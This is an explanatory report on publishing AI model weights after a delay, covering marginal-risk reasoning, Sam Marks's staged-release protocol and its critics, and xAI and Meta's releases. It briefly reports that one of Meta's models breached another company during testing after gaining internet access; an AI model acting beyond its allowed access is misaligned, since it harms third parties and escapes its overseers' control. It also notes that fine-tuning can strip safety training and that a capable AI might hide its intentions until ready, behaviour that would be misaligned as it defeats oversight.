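# Publishing AI model weights after a delay, once the frontier has moved on

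## What does it mean to publish a model's weights late?

In a delayed open-weight release, a company first offers a new AI model only as a service on its own servers. Later, usually after the company or a competitor has released something stronger, it puts the model itself online for anyone to download. This approach falls between publishing at once, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025, and keeping the model closed for good. The delay is meant to make publishing a model less dangerous by waiting until it is no longer among the strongest.

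In the second step, the company publishes the weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

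A model with weights that anyone can download is "open-weight". People often call such models "open source", but that term properly covers the training data and code as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. This distinction matters little for the question of delay, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

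### What a downloader can do

Most people use the leading models through hosted access, where the model runs on the provider's machines and users reach it through an app or an API (a channel between programs). The provider can see and filter the traffic, ban an account, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a common index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on 16 June but noted that the model was unavailable at the time.

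In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had used this control to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It pointed out that with the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five ways open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can access open-weight models. Users can customise them far more deeply, for example by fine-tuning (training the finished model further on new material). Users can also run them locally, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential data to anyone. The developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

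People who can customise a model can also remove its safeguards, such as the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing-linked developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo that training. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone else. Some providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to override safeguards there too, but a provider can at least close the account.

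Not everyone who can download a model's weights can run it, though. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which recommends using at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. When a model that large is published, the people who gain most at first are those with money and engineers, whether they use it for good or ill.

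Publication is also permanent. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main library of open models, can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it, share it or post it elsewhere. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

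Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them once they are public. This is the simplest argument for waiting. Taken alone, though, it would justify waiting forever, so anyone who wants the weights published eventually also has to explain why publishing them in the eighteenth month is safer than in the first.

### Why later might be safer

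There are three separate reasons one could give, and they rest on different facts.

A delay can allow time for use to reveal a model's risks. OpenAI argued in its 2024 comment that laboratory testing can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, and that it had learned what misuse looked like from several years of offering GPT-3 over an API. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point about releasing a model in stages, which lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before releasing the weights. It is harder to know how much the record of a filtered service reveals about an unfiltered copy.

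Another reason is that similar capability is available elsewhere by then, so that publication adds little. The idea behind this is marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues set out in 2024: the risk that an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They propose to assess it one type of misuse at a time, in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
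2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They worked through two examples and reached opposite conclusions. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk from early 2024 models to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and anyone could use these versions without expertise once they were online. So a claim that "the marginal risk is small" means little unless it specifies the misuse.

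The same goes for substitutes. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion without human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises the problem that if every release adds only slightly to what was there before, each can look acceptable while the total rises substantially. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework covers only risks somebody has thought of and offers no way to weigh those risks against the benefits of release.

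The remaining reason is that the world has had time to prepare. OpenAI wrote that if a model posed severe risks, measures outside the model might make its weights safer to release, such as early access for operators of critical infrastructure or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It compared this to security researchers' custom of withholding news of a software flaw until there has been time to fix it. Tse and colleagues define an acceptable release partly by how resilient society is at the time, so the same model can fall above or below their threshold as that resilience changes. But a delay helps only if people use it to prepare, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on whether measures of this kind work against AI risks.

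The three reasons can apply separately. Suppose a company has offered a model called Heron on its servers for eighteen months, and Heron has three abilities that worry people.

Suppose a company's model can find flaws in the software that controls waterworks. The company has studied many attempts to use it this way and knows what it can do. Two models that anyone can download do it equally well. But nobody has prepared, and the waterworks still run the old software.

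Heron can also imitate voices. Banks have prepared for this by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity, and free voice-cloning tools are already widely available as substitutes. But the company blocked all voice requests from the first day, so there is no record of how people would use this ability.

Heron can plan laboratory work with viruses. Outside testers have measured this ability thoroughly, and the firms that make DNA now screen every order. But publishing Heron's weights would still give people an ability that no other available model comes close to matching.

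Eighteen months have passed in all three cases. The abilities are all in one set of weights, so the company can't publish the voices and hold back the viruses without training a different model. The three failures aren't equally serious. If the downloadable substitutes match Heron on waterworks, the waterworks are just as exposed whether or not the company publishes, and their lack of preparation is a poor reason to hold Heron back. That argument doesn't apply to the viruses, where the risk of publishing depends on whether the screening works.

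### Behind what?

People tend to judge whether a model has substitutes by asking whether it has fallen behind. A model can fall behind its developer's best model, the best closed model available, or the best open-weight model, and may do so at times months apart.

Claude Fable 5 illustrates how a model falls behind the frontier, although Anthropic has not published its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates its release to 9 June 2026. Anthropic introduced its successor, Fable 5.1, in September (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 66 and Fable 5 at 62, with Anthropic's Opus 5 in between. Twelve weeks after its release, Fable 5 was old by Anthropic's standards and no longer the best closed model.

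Fable 5 was still ahead of every model anyone could download. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model two points below it. In a later version of the same index, which the newsletter The Code reproduced, Fable 5 led by six points, scoring 50 against 44 for the two best open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The size of the lead depends on which tests the index includes.

That changed with Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 for it on 23 October, against 53 for Fable 5.1. The model was then available only as a service. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) described the model as the company's flagship.

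| Model and date | Against its developer's own best | Against the best closed model | Against the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | Behind Fable 5.1 | Behind Fable 5.1 | Ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, from 4 November 2026 | Behind | Behind | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Is the flagship | Behind Claude Opus 5.5 | Is the best |

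For the 64 days from 1 September to 4 November, Fable 5 was already superseded, but its weights would have been the strongest open weights in the world if Anthropic had published them.

The three comparisons also have different implications for risk. If the developer has a better model of its own, that mostly indicates how much it would lose in sales by publishing the older one. If a rival has a better closed model, the capability exists elsewhere, but the provider can refuse a request or ban a customer. Someone who wants an unmonitored copy can already get one only if a better open-weight model exists, and even then only for the tasks on which the open model is as good. These comparisons cover models that the public can use, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

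The lag of open models behind closed ones is also different from a deliberate delay in publishing weights. Moonshot held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days after opening its service. On the day they appeared, Raschka counted 64 days since a closed model had first reached that level. Moonshot chose to wait the twelve days, but most of the remaining time was what it needed to catch up.

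### Releases that resemble a delay

Some developers publish a new model that is weaker than their best, which can look like publishing an old one. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, releasing the weights on the day it announced the model. A new model has no history of use, so the developer must rely on its own tests. It also may not be much weaker at dangerous tasks. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. A developer can also try to weaken a single skill. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in that model's data before it released the weights. If this works, it is because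 of how Moonshot built the model, not because of any delay.

Releasing a family of models in order of size also differs from delayed release. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 first in 2019, and the largest 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. The largest version was delayed, but the public already had the smaller ones, which OpenAI could no longer control, and the company treated the absence of significant misuse as a reason to continue. In a delayed release, the evidence comes from the same model that the developer will publish, while the provider still controls access to it. Either kind of evidence can miss a dangerous ability, because a smaller model may lack it and a hosted model's filters may keep users from discovering it.

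## Who proposed the delay, and on what reasoning?

In November 2023, AI safety researcher Sam Marks set out a detailed case for delay in *Thoughts on open source AI* (Marks, 2023). He was responding to people worried about AI safety who vaguely favoured a ban on publishing powerful models. He thought a permanent ban was naive, because the danger of publishing a model depends on what defences exist at the time. By 2100, for example, when an aligned superintelligence might exist, GPT-5's weights would hardly be a catastrophic risk. He therefore asked what should happen before a particular model is published.

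He was cautious about his answer. He had thought about the subject for around 15 hours, endorsed the post only about 50%, and expected specialists to already know similar ideas.

### The analogy with cryptographic flaws

At the suggestion of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, Marks drew on cryptographers' version of delayed disclosure, the custom OpenAI later cited. Someone who discovers a flaw warns the people affected, sets a reasonable deadline and, once it passes, may publish the whole attack, including working code. Flaws kept secret for good would go unfixed and pile up until someone hostile found them. The deadline gives everyone a reason to hurry, and publication helps other researchers find more flaws.

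Marks's example is SHA-1, a method of turning a file into a short fingerprint, which people used to check whether anyone had altered the file. Google found a way to attack it. Because so many people were affected, Google publicly demonstrated that the attack worked but left out the details others would have needed to repeat it immediately. The fix was to stop using SHA-1, and Marks says people were given 90 days to do so.

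Commey cites economic work by Arora, Telang and Xu that derives the best delay for society between finding a software flaw and disclosing it. In that setting, everyone expects the vendor to write the patch. An AI model might instead require changes from every email provider, bank and DNA manufacturer, none of which built the model.

Any attacker can find a flaw in SHA-1, whether or not Google publishes it. But the weights of a new model exist only on the developer's machines, so withholding them keeps that model from attackers until somebody steals the weights or trains an equally good model. Waiting is therefore more useful for model weights than for a software flaw, which weakens the case for a short deadline.

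Marks himself worried that biology might be the better comparison. Computer security researchers generally encourage people to look for flaws and disclose them, whereas biosecurity researchers discourage open discussion of vulnerabilities, partly because biological ones can be hard to patch. He mentioned the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who told nobody about his idea for a gene drive (a way of spreading a genetic change through a wild population) until he was sure it favoured defence.

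### Marks's protocol

Marks imagines a company, Mesa, that wants to publish a model called camelidAI. A much more capable closed model, GPT-SoTA (for "state of the art"), already exists and is well behaved. Four things then have to happen in order:

1. **Evaluate the model.** Testers look for significant new harms that people could cause with camelidAI. They get at least the tools that downloaders would have, so they can fine-tune it, build software around it and combine it with GPT-SoTA. They might ask GPT-SoTA for a list of plans for taking over the world, then fine-tune camelidAI to carry out the steps.
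2. **Disclose the harms.** Suppose the testers find that camelidAI can write targeted phishing messages as well as a human expert, but to many more people, and can guide a layperson through making a new pathogen. They report this to the government, an independent monitor or the people affected.
3. **Make society robust to them.** Someone develops a free tool that reliably detects phishing of this quality. The authorities shut down DNA companies that don't screen their orders, or make them use GPT-SoTA to do it.
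4. **Publish the weights.** Mesa may do this once someone has certified that the defences are good enough. If it publishes earlier, others treat it like a hacker who releases an attack without warning. Marks suggests making it liable for the resulting harm, but says he isn't sure.

He put question marks in place of the names of the tester, the recipient of the report and the certifier. These are large gaps, because whoever certifies the defences decides how long the delay lasts.

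Marks considered two special cases. The first was LLaMA-2, which Meta had published that year. He thought it probably made no significant new harm possible, so there was nothing to patch and Meta could publish it. The second was a hypothetical model that had discovered how to turn rocks and air into a black hole. If nobody could defend against that, the model would never be released, and he hoped even strong supporters of open source would agree.

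The protocol usefully gives people something specific to argue about. If testers have shown that camelidAI can engineer a pathogen, Mesa can't dismiss the danger as hype or reply that open source makes the world safer in general. If they find nothing, Mesa can publish. Marks also thought most of the defences would be worth building anyway, because somebody might release a dangerous model illegally.

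The plan relies heavily on GPT-SoTA to help find the harms, design the defences and monitor afterwards. Marks's example assumed that the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one. That gap seemed about right to him in 2023, when LLaMA-2 was slightly worse than the 20-month-old GPT-3.5. If open models overtook closed ones, he wrote, the protocol would become a ban on any model that made significant new harms possible and couldn't also reliably prevent them.

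### Would it be a ban in practice?

Several readers who replied to Marks thought it would be. One argued that the possible new harms are practically endless, especially when testers have to consider every way someone might fine-tune a model and every tool they might combine it with. Nobody could show that the list was complete, so even models far behind the frontier would fail. The reader didn't expect closed models to pass either.

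Marks had much the same worry, and it was his main reason for endorsing the post only about 50%. Millions of users would have GPT-SoTA, not just the testers. A closed model released after the old model's weights were out might also make the old model dangerous when the two were used together. Another reader thought 50% was far too low for a plan of this kind, because if a key assumption has even odds of failing and nobody can improve those odds, the plan has almost no chance of being a good one.

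How much this objection matters depends on how strict the certifier is. Marks required defences only against "significant novel harms", and his LLaMA-2 example shows how much judgement that involves. Participants in a test had found a version of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on virology data useful for working out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Marks still passed the model because it wasn't clear how much worse the participants would have done with only the internet, but a stricter certifier could have refused it on the same evidence.

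The same critic pointed out that many people publish models, often small variations on somebody else's. Outside testers couldn't examine them all, the critic argued, so only companies as large as Meta could comply. Marks answered that he meant the rule for foundation models, the large general models that others build on, and that a threshold for the computing power used in training could define them. This would exempt most hobbyists but do less to help a small company that trains a large model of its own. Another reader expected paperwork and lawyers' fees to keep such companies out, and somebody asked in reply whether keeping them out was the purpose of the rule.

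The critic also expected that, by default, nobody would build the defences or sign the certificate. A software company fixes a flaw because the attack will soon be public, but under Marks's protocol a company that does nothing gets more time, because the dangerous model stays closed. A certifier who approves a model would take the blame if something went wrong and gain little if nothing did.

Marks had seen part of this problem. He admitted that other companies could "drag their feet forever", and suggested that the government fine those that gave the necessary changes too little priority. Fines might work on a DNA company that refuses to screen its orders, but they wouldn't make a cautious official more willing to sign. He still thought the result was fair, because a developer who knows that its model could cause massive harm, and has no plan to prevent it, shouldn't publish.

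Some harms may also have no acceptable defence. One reader asked what would happen if the only way to stop bioweapons was to monitor the entire internet. The reader expected people to propose an unrealistic four-year defence plan, fail to carry it out, and demand publication anyway when the four years were up. Another thought it much easier to build a chatbot that people fall in love with than to build something that stops them from doing so. Marks's rule would keep the weights closed in both cases, so the worry is that people would abandon the rule under pressure, or that it would hardly ever allow publication.

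Marks accepted that the latter was a reasonable guess. If models become capable of causing a catastrophe within a few years and the defences require superintelligence, his protocol is "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If dangerous abilities arrive slowly, it amounts to testing a model and then publishing it. He considered this an advantage, because each side would get the policy it wanted if its own forecast was right.

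### Should there be a deadline?

Cryptographers set a date for publication, but Marks deliberately did not. If a defence needs ten years of technological progress, Mesa has to wait ten years.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed Marks's idea in a Twitter thread in July 2024 and disagreed with him on this point. Ngo wanted open models to trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could evaluate and prepare for the big risks. He believed they already did, so no new rule was necessary. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he favoured a compulsory disclosure period before the weights were released, during which others could build the new model into their defences, perhaps through an API. He wanted the period to have a fixed length, because otherwise the process could easily get "bogged down in red tape and special interests".

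Suppose a new model can write convincing phishing messages and also help design a virus. Email companies could have a filter ready in six months, but a defence against the virus would take ten years. With a fixed delay of one year, the email companies know the date and have good reason to finish in time, but the weights are published nine years before the virus defence is ready. Under Marks's rule, the weights stay closed for the full ten years, but the email companies have no date to work towards. If the filter were the only defence missing, a rival selling access to its own closed model would profit from every month the email companies took to build it.

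A deadline could force publication before anyone is ready, but without one a temporary restriction might never end. Only premature publication is irreversible, which favours Marks's version, with no deadline, for the worst harms. Ngo's version, with a deadline, looks better for phishing and similar harms, where defenders mostly need pressure to prepare.

Ngo's other views fit a fixed period less well. He expected attack to far outpace defence in the long run, because AI would speed up the invention of weapons while human bodies stayed as vulnerable as they are now. He also wrote that almost everyone agrees on great care with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction, but he didn't say whether such a model would still be released after the fixed period. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model capable of creating such weapons,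 and opposes any advance commitment to publish regardless of risk.

There are signs of the open-ended delay that Ngo feared. In July 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the US government would most likely "ban or indefinitely delay" open-weight models meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He considered any form of ban a big mistake. A threshold fixed at the level of particular models would also catch a growing number of ordinary models as the frontier moved on.

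One of Marks's readers objected to the two-year gap. The reader argued that if the best closed model turned out to be capable of making a bioweapon, the world would have to prepare within two years, however unrealistic that was, and would face the same deadline with every new dangerous ability. The objection applies to Marks's picture of a world that is safe because open models are two years behind, and to any fixed period of the kind Ngo wanted, but not to Marks's protocol, which sets no time limit.

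The gap has since become much shorter. According to *Open-weight models*, a data collection by the research group Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. By Ngo's standard of a year or two, this arguably meets the condition for his compulsory period. In 2023, another of Marks's readers expected something like this, reasoning that each further improvement requires so much more computing power that the leaders would struggle to keep a constant lead. The main exception this reader saw was AI that greatly accelerated AI research, which could let the leaders pull away again.

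### Is the existing gap enough?

In August 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people worried about AI shouldn't spend their political influence on banning open models. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had just signed a letter supporting open models. Anthropic hadn't signed, but wrote that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

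He treats the danger of AI escaping human control separately from the danger of people misusing it. On loss of control, he points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so closed models aren't safe either. If closed models do become safe and open ones don't, the closed ones will have about six months' lead in which to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy, and he expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. The safe closed models play much the same role as Marks's GPT-SoTA, except that no rule requires anyone to wait before publishing weights.

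Alexander's argument about misuse assumes that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened. He gives 9/11 and COVID as examples. Campaigning in advance is therefore worth the effort only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of an AI takeover, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking might cause billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks waiting would not be too late, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

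Bioterrorism is the harder case. Alexander notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and that classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax campaign would panic the government. He thinks the strongest counterargument is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody might attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get the public's attention.

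He doesn't address one weakness in the argument. If a government panics and bans open models, the ban can stop only later models, because the one that caused the panic is already on thousands of computers. His approach works if the first open model to do visible damage is far weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe. It also depends on the six months of warning time lasting, which is not guaranteed, and Epoch's average is already a third shorter.

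He admits his position sounds callous, but he thinks fighting such a strong coalition would use up all of safety advocates' goodwill and still fail. He also shares some of the coalition's concerns, since open weights are one of the few ways people could own their AI instead of depending on a company. danielms (2026) starts from a more alarmed position but reaches a similar conclusion in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, arguing that the urgent task is to stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open weights. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

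### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most later proposals follow Marks in making release depend on evidence. Özcan and colleagues found that developers share no standard for deciding how openly to release a model, and they want risk assessments and demonstrated safety to determine this. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the research and architecture first, then offering an API, and releasing the weights once people understand the model's safety better. The AI company Thinking Machines proposes combining safety tests with staged releases and support for defenders in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company also wants to research whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they can, they won't have to hold back a whole model because of one dangerous ability.

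In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute think tank in October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose giving American AI companies protection from antitrust law if they release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The companies want the protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The proposal's main aim is to compete with China. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers turn to Chinese models partly because American releases are voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. But the schedule would be only as predictable as the evaluation results, and Marks and Ngo's disagreement would arise again whenever a model failed.

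*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring companies to publish a much smaller, less dangerous relative of each frontier model after a set delay. It suggests existing export-control law as one way to enforce the requirement. Researchers could study the small model, while the large model's weights could stay closed.

The closest existing policy to Ngo's fixed period is a voluntary American scheme. Fortune (2026) reported in August that developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. However, the scheme reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, and a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. The 30 days also come before public release, so they provide no record of how customers use the model.

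Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, wants no delay. Jake Gold, a software engineer, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the day in September when Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Gold proposed a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model on the day they offer it to the public. Companies could still keep internal and research models closed. Gold also wanted to slow AI development, and acknowledged that this would be a real sacrifice for Anthropic. But such a law would rule out the period of hosted access on which Marks and Ngo both relied, and a company with a dangerous model could comply only by publishing its weights immediately or not offering the model to the public.

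## Which developers have published older models, and what did they do?

So far, companies have decided for themselves whether and when to publish an older model. The clearest examples are Grok 2.5 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Muse Spark 1.2 from Meta. Each company first offered the model on its own servers, then published its weights after releasing a newer model. Marks proposed that someone outside the company certify that the world was ready, and Ngo wanted a delay of fixed length, but neither condition applied to these releases.

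### xAI: two releases and a broken promise

xAI began offering its chatbot Grok to some users of X, Musk's social network, in November 2023. On 17 March 2024, about four and a half months later, it published the weights of Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell a work as long as they keep its notices and mark their changes. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, accusing it of abandoning its promise to develop AI openly. That gave him a motive for publishing that had nothing to do with the model's age or safety.

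xAI released only the base model, meaning the model as it stood when the main stage of training ended in October 2023. People on X had been using a version with further training in how to hold a conversation. Whatever xAI learned from watching them was about that version, and not about the one it published.

xAI published Grok-1 eleven days before announcing Grok-1.5, so Grok-1 wasn't old even by xAI's standards. These dates don't support TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), which gives Grok-1 as an example of xAI opening previous-generation models once newer versions have stabilised.

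Musk did describe such a policy in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. He said the company's general approach was to open the previous version once the next one was fully out, and he expected Grok 3 to be mature enough within a few months. This report calls such a rule a successor trigger, because a newer model ends the wait for the older one. But xAI also decides when the newer model counts as "fully out". It published the older weights six months later, after it had also released Grok 4.

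On 23 August 2025, xAI published the weights of a model that Musk called Grok 2.5. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that the weights on Hugging Face were for Grok 2. Counting from Grok 2's launch in August 2024, the delay was about twelve months. In the post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, Musk called the model "our best model last year" and gave no reason for releasing it then. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presented the release as a challenge to China's lead in freely available AI.

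The licence was much stricter than Grok-1's. According to The Decoder, people could use the model freely for research and non-commercial projects, but commercial users had to follow xAI's guidelines. Anyone who passed the model on had to credit xAI and include the words "Powered by xAI". The licence also banned using the model to develop or train other large AI models, and Deccan Chronicle cites AI engineer Tim Kellogg, who called some of the terms anti-competitive. So xAI still worried that rivals might profit from the model, even after a year's delay and two newer models. The terms did little for safety, since a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

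In the same post, Musk promised that Grok 3 would be open source "in about 6 months", or around late February 2026. That would have been roughly a year after Grok 3's launch, the same delay as for Grok 2, so people could reasonably have started to expect one old Grok model a year. On 8 February 2026, when someone on X asked him about making Grok 3 openly available, he answered "Yes". This only repeated his earlier pledge, though TechBriefly wrote that it fulfilled it.

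xAI appears not to have published Grok 3's weights by early December 2026. By then the promise was more than nine months overdue and the model was almost 22 months old. The condition Musk set in February 2025 had also been met long before, unless he doesn't consider Grok 4 fully released. He could have had a good reason to wait, such as a danger xAI discovered in testing, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether the delay was due to caution or neglect. If a company wants others to learn about risk from its delays, it has to explain why it extended them.

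### Meta: an open model that became old while people waited for it

Meta was earlier known for publishing its models without a long period of hosted access first. It launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023. This initially set it apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Over the following year the company released both open and closed models.

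On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from a new team under Alexandr Wang, as a closed model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that the company already planned to release a version under an open-source licence. Meta kept updating the closed model, and on 5 August it released version 1.2, which focused on programming (Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026).

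Five days later, Meta promised to publish the weights of version 1.2. It also released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, trained to imitate Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world.

Nolan described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow "in the next few weeks". Meta was therefore proposing to publish its best available model after a short delay, and hadn't said it would wait for a successor.

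Meta released the weights of version 1.2 on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open, after more than nine weeks rather than a few. The model was then 71 days old, and Meta had two better ones: version 1.3, which Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported on 2 September, and the still stronger Muse Wonder, which launched on 12 October. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer opening an older model, but the model seems to have been old only because Meta released it late.

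Muse Spark Open was also less outdated than its version number suggests. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by a team at Meta, states that it shares its base model with version 1.3. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge, and developers often make several versions by training one base further in different ways. People who downloaded Muse Spark Open therefore got the same base as a model that Meta was still offering only as a service. They would need suitable data, computing power and skill to repeat Meta's later improvements, but they wouldn't have to train a base model themselves.

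A successor trigger that counts version numbers can mislead if the worrying ability comes from the base model, because the release of version 1.3 doesn't show whether that ability has become old. Muse Wonder is a better marker, since Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as having a larger and stronger base model than the Muse Spark series.

### Why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed

On the day Meta launched Muse Wonder, it hadn't said whether it would ever publish the model's weights. In September, it also hadn't decided whether to publish those of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

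About a week later, Wang answered that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. The company does want to keep offering good open alternatives.

Security is the reason closest to the case for delay. In September Wang had told Axios that safety was one of the most important topics inside Meta because it was developing more powerful models. Axios also reported that one of Meta's models had breached another company during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. Wang said Meta hadn't needed to pause any work, but had put much more into safety and alignment.

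Meta also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. It sells access to Muse Wonder through its API and its programming tool, reserves the fuller version for subscribers, and plans to use the model to develop more specialised ones. If the weights were public, other companies could sell the same model. The two motives may both have mattered, and outsiders can't tell how much each one did.

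The decision fits awkwardly with some of Zuckerberg's arguments. Kitson contrasts it with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. In Meta's defence, a hosted model that customers can use isn't secret in the way an unreleased one is. But Zuckerberg also complained in his essay about control by a few companies, and that complaint applies to Muse Wonder as much as to OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models.

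Competition best explains why Meta opened the older model at all. Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Reflection and the French company Mistral had both announced new models, but Meta released its weights first.

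Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open above Z.AI's GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models released in the summer. Meta could therefore have argued that stronger substitutes were already available. That would have been reasonable for general ability, but a ranking on a general index doesn't establish that the substitutes were stronger for any particular kind of misuse. Meta's announcement instead called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, which is a claim about how much the release added.

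### What Meta did before publishing

According to the PyTorch post, Meta gave the open version additional safety training during the wait. The training was meant to make the model harder to misuse without the hosted version's filters and other guardrails, which don't come with a download.

Some observers thought this training had broken the model, because it scored lower than version 1.3 despite coming out later. Lambert considered it much more likely that the model was version 1.2 with improved safety behaviour. If so, the training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point. Wang's statement in August that Meta was preparing version 1.2 for release supports Lambert's explanation.

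The extra training should help against casual misuse, and it protects people who run the model as Meta supplied it. It offers much less protection against someone willing to retrain the model. On the day of the release, Meta's PyTorch team added support for Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a tool for training models further. Much of the usefulness of open weights to honest developers comes from such tools, but Meta can't prevent other people from using them to make the model harmful.

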